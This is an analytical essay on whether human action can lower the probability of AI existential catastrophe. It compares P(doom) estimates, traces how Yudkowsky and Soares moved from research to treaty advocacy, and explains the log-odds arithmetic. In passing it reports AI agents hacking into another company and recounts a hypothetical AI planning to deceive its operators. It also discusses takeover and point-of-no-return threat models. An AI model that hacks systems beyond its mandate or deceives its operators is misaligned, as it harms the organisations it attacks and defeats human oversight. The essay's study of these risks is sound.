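# Whether human action can change the probability of AI catastrophe, and how far to defer to pessimistic experts

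## The question and the terms it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. Developers and academics have debated it for decades. The wider public joined the debate in 2026, after two events described in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). About 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company over the summer, and the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade.

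Some specialists, called pessimists here, think catastrophe is very likely if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. This doesn't imply that humanity is finished whatever it does, though listeners often take them to mean that. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may also think it very preventable, and someone who thinks it fairly unlikely may still believe it is entirely beyond our influence.

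Suppose one forecaster, Ruth, gives a 90% chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence soon and 5% if nobody does. Another, Owen, gives 20% either way, perhaps because he thinks weaker systems are dangerous enough on their own. Holding off on superintelligence would cut the risk by 85 percentage points on Ruth's estimates and not at all on Owen's, even though Ruth sounds like the one who has given up.

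Now suppose a journalist asks both of them for a single unconditional figure. Owen says 20%. Ruth has to weight her two figures by how likely she thinks it is that someone builds the thing. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she gets 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5%. If she expects governments to step in, and gives only a 10% chance that anyone builds it soon, she gets 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5%. Her figure is then lower than Owen's, even though she is more frightened of the technology. This probably happens with real forecasts too. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* says that some of the optimistic forecasts surely assume governments will ban or curb the technology, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason against regulating it.

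### What the words mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as losing control to AI for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" in the strict biological sense, with no living member of the species left, and notes that a disaster could kill billions without causing it. An AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. Permanent loss of control need not kill anyone. A forecaster's probability of extinction therefore can't be higher than their probability of existential catastrophe, and it may be much lower.

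There is no record of past superintelligences from which to count how often things went badly. The numbers in this debate are therefore credences, or degrees of belief, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. People who state them tend to admit that they lack such data. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that he knows of no quantitative model and no class of similar past events that could supply a figure. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate the lectures honour, called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. I think most forecasters would say the numbers still have value, because a credence can rest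 on better or worse reasons, and because numbers can be subtracted from each other, unlike phrases such as "serious risk".

P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Two people's figures are comparable only if they refer to the same event, over the same time span and under the same condition. Many of these figures are conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one event assuming that another happens. Ruth's 90%, for example, assumes that someone builds superintelligence soon.

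What Ruth and Owen disagree about most is the sensitivity of the risk to action. For two courses of action A and B, it is

P(catastrophe given A) − P(catastrophe given B).

If A is building superintelligence soon and B is holding off, Ruth's sensitivity is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and Owen's is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.

The value depends on which A and B one picks, so "can we do anything about it?" has no single answer, even for one person. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an unusually full set of figures in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He puts the chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity at 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary corporate incentives push them. At the current level of effort he puts it at 20%, which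 gives a sensitivity of 30 points. He also estimates the effect of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. He sees a difference of 20 points in P(doom) between a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre one that its company rushes along.

Alexander thinks there is about a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger, his 20% P(doom) should fall to 60% of that, or 12%. He leaves it at about 20% for two reasons. A pause mostly delays the danger, and P(doom) counts a later catastrophe the same as an earlier one. Pauses are also likelier in worlds that were already going fairly well, where AI arrives later and frightening accidents give people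 more warning. Learning that a pause had happened would then be good news beyond anything the pause itself achieved. The probability of catastrophe if we learn that A happened can therefore be quite different from the probability if we bring A about and leave the rest of the situation as it is. For sensitivity to action, "given A" has to mean the second.

### What people currently estimate

The table below gives estimates that individuals and survey teams published in 2025 and 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports his estimate and his remark that he doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, so he is closer to Ruth than to a fatalist. Evan Hubinger works on alignment at Anthropic. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, calls his own estimate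 "ridiculously high"; it appears in the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and his estimate appears in SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Two rows come from groups. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the latest survey results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The percentage in the Delphi row comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

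| Who | Estimate | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, in Gioino | over 50% | humans no longer around | 10 years | none stated |
| Hubinger, in the Los Angeles Times | over 10% | human extinction | 10 years | none stated |
| Irving, in SMARTmania | about 50% | human extinction | none stated | none stated |
| Nanda, in The Jerusalem Post | at least 10% | human extinction | none stated | none stated |
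| Christiano | about 50% | AI systems take control and humans cannot stop them | three years for a "high risk"; none stated for the 50% | developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 20% | the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | none stated | AI reaches that point; safety effort stays at its current level |
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | median 10%, mean 18.3% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none stated | none stated |
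| Delphi panel, in NDTV Profit | 21.5% | catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, e.g. over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | to 2030 | business as usual |

Few of these rows can be compared directly. Those for Soares and Hubinger can, because both men name the same event and the same decade, and neither attaches a condition. But both gave only a lower bound ("more than"), so the difference between their estimates is uncertain. Irving and Nanda also refer to the same event, but neither gives a date.

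Christiano's coin-flip forecast differs from Soares's, despite their apparent agreement. Christiano is estimating the chance of a takeover, which he thinks would probably kill many people but which would count even if it didn't. His figure also assumes the fastest and easiest route to advanced AI, and he hopes the risk is much lower on the route developers actually take. He gives no number for that second route, saying only that the risk remains "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses, so we can't calculate the difference in risk between the two routes.

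Alexander's 20% is too low to compare with estimates that include permanent disempowerment. If the first AIs past the point of no return spare humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or engineered plague along the way. His total is therefore 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%, and the 20% figure leaves out more than half of it. The share attributable to AI is somewhat smaller than 44%, because some of the risk comes from nuclear war and bioweapons.

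The Delphi figure belongs in a separate table from estimates of extinction risk. A million deaths would be horrific, but it would take more than eight thousand such disasters to equal the Earth's present population, and a $100 billion loss could occur without any deaths. Press reports that set "21.5% chance of catastrophe" beside a 10% chance of extinction are comparing events of very different sizes.

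### The AI Impacts survey

People quote AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers more than any other. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The team collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate nearly everything in the current news. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. It warns that the sample doesn't represent the whole AI industry and probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which publish less at those venues than they used to.

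The main question is how likely researchers think it is that progress in AI will one day wipe out humanity, or strip it of power in a way that is "similarly permanent and severe". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reads the lower quartile as 1% and the upper quartile as 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. These high answers pull the mean far above the median.

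Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* blamed the alarm in the 2023 survey round on its wording. The wording did affect the answers. In their peer-reviewed account of that round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. But every version mentioned extinction, so comparing them can't show what people would say unprompted. Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about another risk, such as deepfakes.

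A change of audience and a small change of wording can move the answer much further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to attendees at a Harvard University event. Their median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers of 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question included the word "unimpeded". The last difference matters most here because the audience was asked to set aside the chance that somebody intervenes, whereas the researchers could include that chance or not.

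*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of putting the researchers' question to 241 language models. The models were trained on human writing, so their estimate is hardly independent of human opinion.

### Three questions to keep apart

The first question is whether action changes the probability. A list of P(doom) figures isn't enough to answer it, because Ruth and Owen could both appear on the list at 20%. Answering it requires reasons to think that a particular step, such as more alignment research or an enforced halt, would or wouldn't make a difference.

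Someone who thinks the pessimists are probably wrong, but isn't sure, must still decide what to do about a modest chance that they are right. That decision depends on the probability, the downsides of precautions and how much is at stake. AI researchers' survey answers show how little the probability alone determines the choice. About half of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable, yet when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

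Another question is how much weight to give the pessimists' views. Most people can't check a technical argument about how a superintelligence would behave, so they can only defer, which means adopting or moving towards someone's credence because that person holds it. Hanania notes that an expert consensus is usually safe to trust, but that experts have no consensus on this subject. Deference can also be partial. Someone might trust Soares about what a superintelligence would do but doubt his judgement of what governments can be persuaded to ban, since knowing a lot about the first does little to qualify him to judge the second.

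## What Yudkowsky and Soares claim, and on what condition

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president. People who cite them attribute at least three claims to them. The fatalist reading is that catastrophe is nearly certain whatever anyone does. The conditional reading is that it is nearly certain if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The political reading is that it is nearly certain because humanity won't stop, although it could.

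Only the fatalist reading implies that human action has roughly no effect on the probability of catastrophe. The conditional reading leaves open what happens if nobody builds superintelligence, and how likely it is that somebody will. The political reading adds a forecast about companies and governments. Someone who accepts it can believe that a halt would cut the risk enormously and still expect no halt. Ruth would hold roughly this view if she lost her faith in governments. Yudkowsky's writing since 2022 contains support for each of these readings, so it helps to take the texts in chronological order.

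### The April 2022 post

The best evidence for the fatalist reading is a post Yudkowsky published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He opens by writing that humanity isn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He argues that since survival is "unattainable", people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He puts the chance of survival so low that doubling it would only take it from 0% to 0%.

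Yudkowsky backs this up with a story. Researchers who study the insides of AI systems warn DeepMind that its newest system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they should do, but nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't deceive them. They carry on because the warning isn't certain and rivals are close behind. Yudkowsky says stopping wouldn't have saved anyone, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. He also denies that the problem is mainly getting people to listen. Taken on their own, these passages describe a world in which neither research nor restraint by a couple of companies makes a noticeable difference, and it's fair to call that fatalism or something very close to it.

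However, Yudkowsky dismisses restraint only in the case where two companies hold back while a third continues. He doesn't work out what would happen if everyone stopped, and he mentions a huge coordination effort only as something humanity might try and fail at. The managers in his story also excuse carrying on by saying that if the gloomy prophecies are true, nobody can do anything about them. Yudkowsky is mocking this fatalism as one way people talk themselves into going ahead.

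Most of the post is Yudkowsky answering questions from an imaginary reader. The reader first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," he replies, and asks how that would improve the odds of survival. He admits to trying less hard than he did when he thought the chance was around 50%, having partly burned himself out in those years, but he thinks that fighting a little longer still counts. He measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, a scale that can't include a probability of exactly zero. He also says people might survive if his picture of AI turned out to be wrong in a helpful direction and they had prepared to take advantage of it. He doesn't expect this, since surprises in difficult engineering usually make things worse. But the scale he uses and the possibility he describes both imply that his "0%"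 is a very small number rounded down.

Yudkowsky seems to have meant the pessimism in his post, although it is dated April Fools' Day, because he included the joke for readers who need it. Near the end, the imaginary reader asks whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true. Just before this exchange, he explains that he is including it because some people might panic on hearing such things, and one should leave them an easy line of retreat.

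Yudkowsky expressed the same despair in late 2021, without joking. MIRI's 2024 strategy update quotes him as seeing no way out "through hard work alone" and hoping at best to prepare for an unknown miracle. The announcement's date does cast doubt on its heading, and the update supports that doubt. It describes 2021 and 2022 as a time when MIRI looked for better plans while continuing some research on a smaller scale, and it never lists dignity as a strategy. So the despair was probably sincere, but the announcement was at least half a joke and the zeros were rhetoric.

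Readers at the time disagreed about what he was asking of them. One prominent reply called the slogan emotionally tantamount to giving up. Another reader wrote that the post had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves.

### A list of reasons, with an exception in it

Two months later, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) set out 43 points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability, would kill everyone. It is as gloomy as the April post but far more explicit about its conditions. Yudkowsky states at the start that he isn't claiming anything is impossible in principle. He thinks humanity could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if it had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also doesn't claim that ordinary human science would fail if it had a century and unlimited retries. He considers the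 problem lethal because humanity has limited time and can't learn from a first failure that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky does not demand perfect safety. He would accept an AI that could do the necessary work with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His predictions cover anything that remotely resembles the current path, along with any other path "we can easily jump to", so they would still apply to a modestly reformed version of today's AI industry.

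The fourth point contains the strongest argument for fatalism. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. If the powerful developers all held back together, they would only delay the deadline. But he adds that the deadline would lift if progress in computer hardware and software both stopped completely across the whole Earth. So even in mid-2022, when he sounded most hopeless, he thought governments could change the outcome.

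He didn't pursue it, and looked instead to what he called a "pivotal act", in which the first group with a sufficiently powerful and aligned AI uses it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI. He didn't advocate this, and offered it only to show how much power such an act would take. His route to a worldwide halt therefore required somebody to solve alignment first and then use the resulting AI to stop everyone else.

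The last few points are closer to the political reading. Yudkowsky compares our world with imaginary surviving worlds that have a written plan, started work decades earlier and sent half of their would-be string theorists into alignment. This comparison makes sense only if what people do affects whether they survive. He doesn't think competence guarantees survival, though, because he thinks many of the better-run worlds die anyway. Some of the opportunities he describes have also already been lost, so they are little help to anyone choosing what to do now. It is easy to confuse the claim that humanity could have prevented catastrophe with the claim that it still can, and in 2022 Yudkowsky was much more confident of the first.

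### From research to a treaty

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but declined to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he expected everyone to die if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". He added that humanity could in principle survive creating one, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, which is far longer than six months.

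Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold, and they would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war. This is close to the exception in *AGI Ruin*, since the limits on chips deal with hardware and the falling cap is meant to offset improvements in software. He didn't promise that the plan would work. He wrote that if governments adopted all of it, there would be a chance that his partner's young daughter would live.

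The article also argues against fatalism. Yudkowsky describes AI researchers who think they are heading for catastrophe, believe that others will continue if they quit, and conclude that they might as well keep going. He calls this a stupid state of affairs and asks the rest of humanity to help them out of it. On this account, fatalism inside the industry helps keep the danger growing.

Later in 2023, a profile in TIME reported that Yudkowsky still believed there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The profile didn't say that this figure assumed business as usual, but it was paraphrasing him and may have left out a condition. One commenter in a forum thread about his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* took him to be more than 99% sure of doom on that assumption. The commenter's own figure on the same assumption was below 20%, which made the proposed airstrikes look "absolutely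 insane" to them.

If the 99% is unconditional, all the routes to survival, including a successful halt, add up to 1%. If he also thought a halt would give humanity an even chance, he could put the chance of a halt at no more than 2%, because half of 2% already uses up the whole 1%. This fits the political reading, in which a halt would help enormously but is very unlikely to happen. If the 99% assumes business as usual, it doesn't show how likely he thought a halt was. Either way, people are wrong to quote the figure as proof that he thinks nothing can help, because it doesn't give the chance of survival after a halt.

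MIRI as a whole also turned from research to politics. According to its 2024 strategy update, by its chief executive Malo Bourgon, the institute began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began its last big research push in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares was writing that the push had "largely failed".

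In 2023 MIRI reordered its priorities. It would first seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, with public communication supporting that aim and research probably coming last. Bourgon says this was because MIRI had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time and more hopeful about persuading people. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, but politicians were listening. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Yudkowsky told TIME that when he went on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2023, he had "expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened.

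None of this made MIRI optimistic. Bourgon writes that MIRI's policy work seems very unlikely to save us, and that every other plan he knows of seems even less likely to. He is ranking actions by how much they might change the probability of catastrophe, which would be pointless if none of them could change it. As a fallback, if governments won't agree to a moratorium yet, he proposes that they build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, and decide later whether to use it.

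A commenter on the update objected that if alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, a temporary pause only postpones the catastrophe. MIRI's proposed halt would last until humanity understood the problem drastically better. Soares and Yudkowsky think that people of present-day intelligence shouldn't be attempting alignment at all, and that humanity should use the time to make smarter people, for instance by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and then leave the problem to them. This makes the long-term benefit of a halt depend on another technology that doesn't exist. Another commenter thought that this technology was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was perhaps only a few years off. A halt might still be worth having for the extra years, but it would need to be very long to achieve what Soares and Yudkowsky want.

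A third commenter thought the change of strategy would do harm, because MIRI would put people off technical research without influencing politicians. A member of MIRI also disagreed with the change, and added a note to the update arguing that research was still the institute's strength, particularly research that could help regulators set standards, and that trying to influence the AI companies was more likely to work than hoping for much regulation within three years. This member disagreed about which kind of work would help most, but assumed that some of it would help.

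### The book's "if"

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim is that if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", and based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI, then everyone on Earth will die. They insist that they aren't exaggerating for effect. This is an extremely strong claim about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will.

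Reviewers and summarisers have generally kept some version of the condition. The Lawfare reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's real focus is what might happen if engineers succeed in building superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls loss of control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. In the introduction to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse*, a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast with Soares, the condition is that we keep going down the path we're on.

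These conditions differ slightly. "The path we're on" includes politics and business as well as engineering, so a treaty would change the path even if nobody learned anything new about AI. "Current techniques" refers to how people build the system. A treaty wouldn't change those techniques, but it could stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The thesis therefore leaves open two ways to avoid catastrophe. Either nobody builds a superintelligence, or somebody builds one with very different methods and a much better understanding. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* traces the thesis to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that we don't really know how to ensure alignment. People can sometimes learn what they don't yet know.

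A sceptic might complain that "remotely like" is too vague. AI methods change every year, and if a superintelligence turned out to be harmless, Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that its builders had abandoned current techniques. The claim would be easier to test if the book said how different a method has to be to fall outside it. *AGI Ruin* suggests that it would have to be very different, since Yudkowsky there counts even the paths that developers could easily switch to as deadly.

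The words "any company or group, anywhere" matter just as much for policy. A single builder is enough to meet the condition, so a ban in one country or a promise by one company leaves the danger in place. The 2022 worry about Facebook was the same. In the April post it came across as a reason to despair of restraint, but in the book it leads Yudkowsky and Soares to call for international restraint.

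DT Next's newspaper profile *DoomsdAI* describes their goal a little too broadly, as stopping the development of AI. MIRI wrote in its 2024 update that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. In May 2026, Bourgon similarly said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI* that it would be great to build superintelligence at some point if people could properly steer it.

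Writing a book like this or campaigning for a treaty doesn't by itself rule out fatalism, because the April 2022 post had already offered a motive for acting without hope. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, reports that the book is blunt because MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully hedged messages and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly. Bourgon's account of why MIRI changed course is better evidence against fatalism. He says that MIRI became more hopeful when people responded, and someone who thought the outcome was fixed would have had no reason to.

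One can also accept the structure of the claim without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. The reviewer in another *Book Review*, on the GreaterWrong site, is less confident than they are about what would follow from building superintelligence, but agrees that many people should have started work on the problem early.

### What Soares said in October 2026

Soares gave his ten-year estimate of more than 50% on a podcast in October 2026, in answer to Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic. Gioino quotes Soares's fuller remark about inevitability: "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality. I don't think it's inevitable."

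"More than 50%" and "everyone dies" are compatible because they answer different questions. Soares compares facing a superintelligence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen: he is sure who would win but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. That confidence assumes a superintelligence already exists. His ten-year figure, like the single figure Ruth gave the journalist, also has to include the chance that nobody builds one by then. If building one is almost always fatal, a ten-year risk of, say, 60% would mean about a 60% chance that somebody builds one within ten years. Soares gave only a lower bound, so his actual estimate could be much higher.

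Soares also mentioned that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for about a decade. He could make that choice without having given up, as long as he thinks he probably won't live to retire. He adapted an image from a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis imagined the atomic bomb falling on people who were playing tennis instead of cowering under desks. In Soares's version, people are lobbying their governments for treaties when it falls.

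The actions Soares favours are all meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Gioino reports that, with unlimited money, Soares would buy the chip supply chain and refuse to sell any more chips. He didn't choose to spend the money on alignment research, which was MIRI's work for most of its history. He can also imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. In 2022 Yudkowsky was still looking for an aligned machine that could stop all the others, but four years later Soares wants governments to do this.

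Soares even took some hope from the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, because it demonstrated part of his argument in public and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm. He thinks that people who have seen a warning may still act on it, whereas a fatalist would have taken the attack as one more bad sign.

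## How log odds measure the effect of action

Suppose researchers find a practical way to work out what an AI system knows and how it thinks. Someone who started with a 20% chance of catastrophe might be impressed enough to lower it to 10%, while someone who started at 99% might be just as impressed and lower it to 98%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's April 2022 post used this example to argue that two such people mostly agree about how much progress the discovery represents, even though one estimate falls by ten percentage points and the other by one. Their disagreement is about how far humanity still has to go.

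The optimist and the pessimist nearly agree on the discovery's effect when it is measured in odds. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe, where "survival" means avoiding an existential catastrophe of any kind. The discovery multiplies the optimist's odds of survival by 2.25, from 4:1 to 9:1, and the pessimist's by 2.02, from 1:99 to 2:98.

### From odds to an S-shaped curve

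If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p). A 50% chance gives odds of 1, an 80% chance gives 4 and a 20% chance gives 1/4. The log odds, x, are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

x = ln(p/(1 − p))

Even odds give x = 0, better odds a positive number and worse odds a negative one. As p approaches 0% or 100%, x runs off towards minus or plus infinity. Solving for p gives the logistic function:

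p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Its graph is the logistic success curve, an S lying on its side. To see how much a small improvement in log odds does for the probability, take the slope:

dp/dx = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))²

This is the product of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is p, and e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 1 − p. So the slope is p(1 − p).

At 50% the slope is 0.25, its highest value. Adding 0.1 to the log odds, which raises the odds by about a tenth, then adds roughly 2.5 percentage points. At 1% the slope is 0.0099, and the same improvement adds only a tenth of a point. Near 0%, doubling the odds roughly doubles the probability, but this adds little because the probability is so small. Near 100%, doubling the odds roughly halves the chance of failure, which also adds little because that chance is already small.

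The table shows what happens when the odds of survival double.

| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1:9,999 | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1:99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 1:4 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 4:1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The slope formula is exact only for very small steps. Doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to the log odds, so starting from 50%, the formula gives a gain of 17.3 percentage points instead of the true 16.7. The formula overshoots because the curve flattens as the probability rises above 50%.

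The 99% row is a problem for optimists because the curve has the same slope at 99% as at 1%, so people who are almost sure of safety must also expect little from action. Under this model, someone who calls safety work unnecessary should expect gains about as small as someone who calls it hopeless. Small gains can still matter, because with about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point saves around 800,000 lives on average.

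### A project with million-to-one odds

MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* applies the curve to an imaginary start-up that wants to send out drones to buy and sell goods. Coral, a computer security expert, thinks the start-up's boss has no idea how to protect the drones from thieves. Amber, who has invested in the start-up, begs Coral to help anyway, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable to the drones' customers.

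Coral replies that extra effort doesn't add percentage points like that. She puts the odds against success at 1,000,000:1. If the two of them are very polite and get a few tips across, they might make success five times as likely and bring the odds to 200,000:1. That would raise the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, both of which round to 0.0% at one decimal place. She thinks it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80% if a project started at 15%. The arithmetic supports her, since the same fivefold improvement in the odds would take a 15% chance to about 47%.

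The numbers are invented, and Coral doesn't derive the million from anything, but she gives specific reasons for her pessimism. The boss dismisses security concerns and wants to beat competitors to market, and an outside adviser would have little power over him. She suggests trying to start a different project under someone who understands security, but warns that this would also be very hard. So even in the dialogue, the hopeless position on the curve applies to one project and one way of helping it. Someone can think that advising the boss is futile and still think that replacing him would change a great deal.

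### Dignity as a unit

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky used the same idea to measure moral effort. He counted "dignity" in bits of log odds, so doubling the odds of survival earns one bit. He described this as doubling the chance of survival, which is nearly the same when the chance is tiny. The two differ when the chance is larger. Going from 40% to 80%, for example, doubles the chance but multiplies the odds by six, which earns about 2.6 bits.

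His reason for the unit was mainly psychological. People find it hard to keep working when their chances still round to 0% after a success, but measuring in bits makes the gain visible. A reader of the post explained this as a change of goal. Someone whose goal is survival, which either happens or doesn't, may stop trying if they expect to fail, but they can add a little to the log odds today however bad the overall prospects are.

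Yudkowsky also wanted to protect people from false hope. He worried about people who assume an unlikely scheme will work because otherwise everyone dies. They usually make more than one such assumption, and three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each leave them planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. Counting bits is supposed to let them admit how bad things look and still have a reason to choose one plan over another.

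However, a count of bits gained doesn't show how many are still needed. Commenters argued about what Yudkowsky's "0%" meant, and one said that a chance as low as one in a billion would be crazy. Chances of one in a billion and one in a thousand might both be written as 0%, but reaching even odds takes about 30 bits from the first and about 10 from the second.

### Critics of the name

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, accepts the aim of maximising log odds but calls the slogan depressing. Its author searched for the phrase online and found pages about terminally ill patients ending their lives. The reply suggests "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the few draws that could still win, and plays as if one of them might come. The author describes this as Yudkowsky's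 strategy with a better attitude. He also mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

Several commenters thought the new slogan also had problems. They argued that nobody can list every way humanity might survive, the way a card player can often list the outs. People who think they have found the only way to survive may ruin others they haven't noticed, and doing great damage is much easier than solving alignment.

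One commenter defended dignity on the grounds that people can detect it more easily than a change in risk. If two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, a person may still be able to tell which is saner and more careful. The commenter compared this to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are. That seems like a reasonable working habit, but it makes dignity a judgement about conduct, and measuring it in bits then adds little. Sensible conduct may raise the odds of survival, but calling it dignified doesn't establish whether it does or by how much.

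Another reader wasn't sure what the log odds added, and had seen no argument about the chances of success rigorous enough to make the mathematics useful. This complaint is hard to dismiss, because without data on the odds of survival, nobody can check a claim that an action raised them by half a bit.

A reply to that reader pointed out that people can sometimes judge a piece of progress without knowing the total. Someone opening a combination lock in the dark may not be able to see how many dials it has, but learning which of ten possible digits is correct on one dial is worth about 3.3 bits whether two more dials remain or nine. This explains well how an optimist and a pessimist could agree about a discovery. But it assumes they know the digit is correct, and alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result is part of the solution at all.

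### A bit isn't always worth the same

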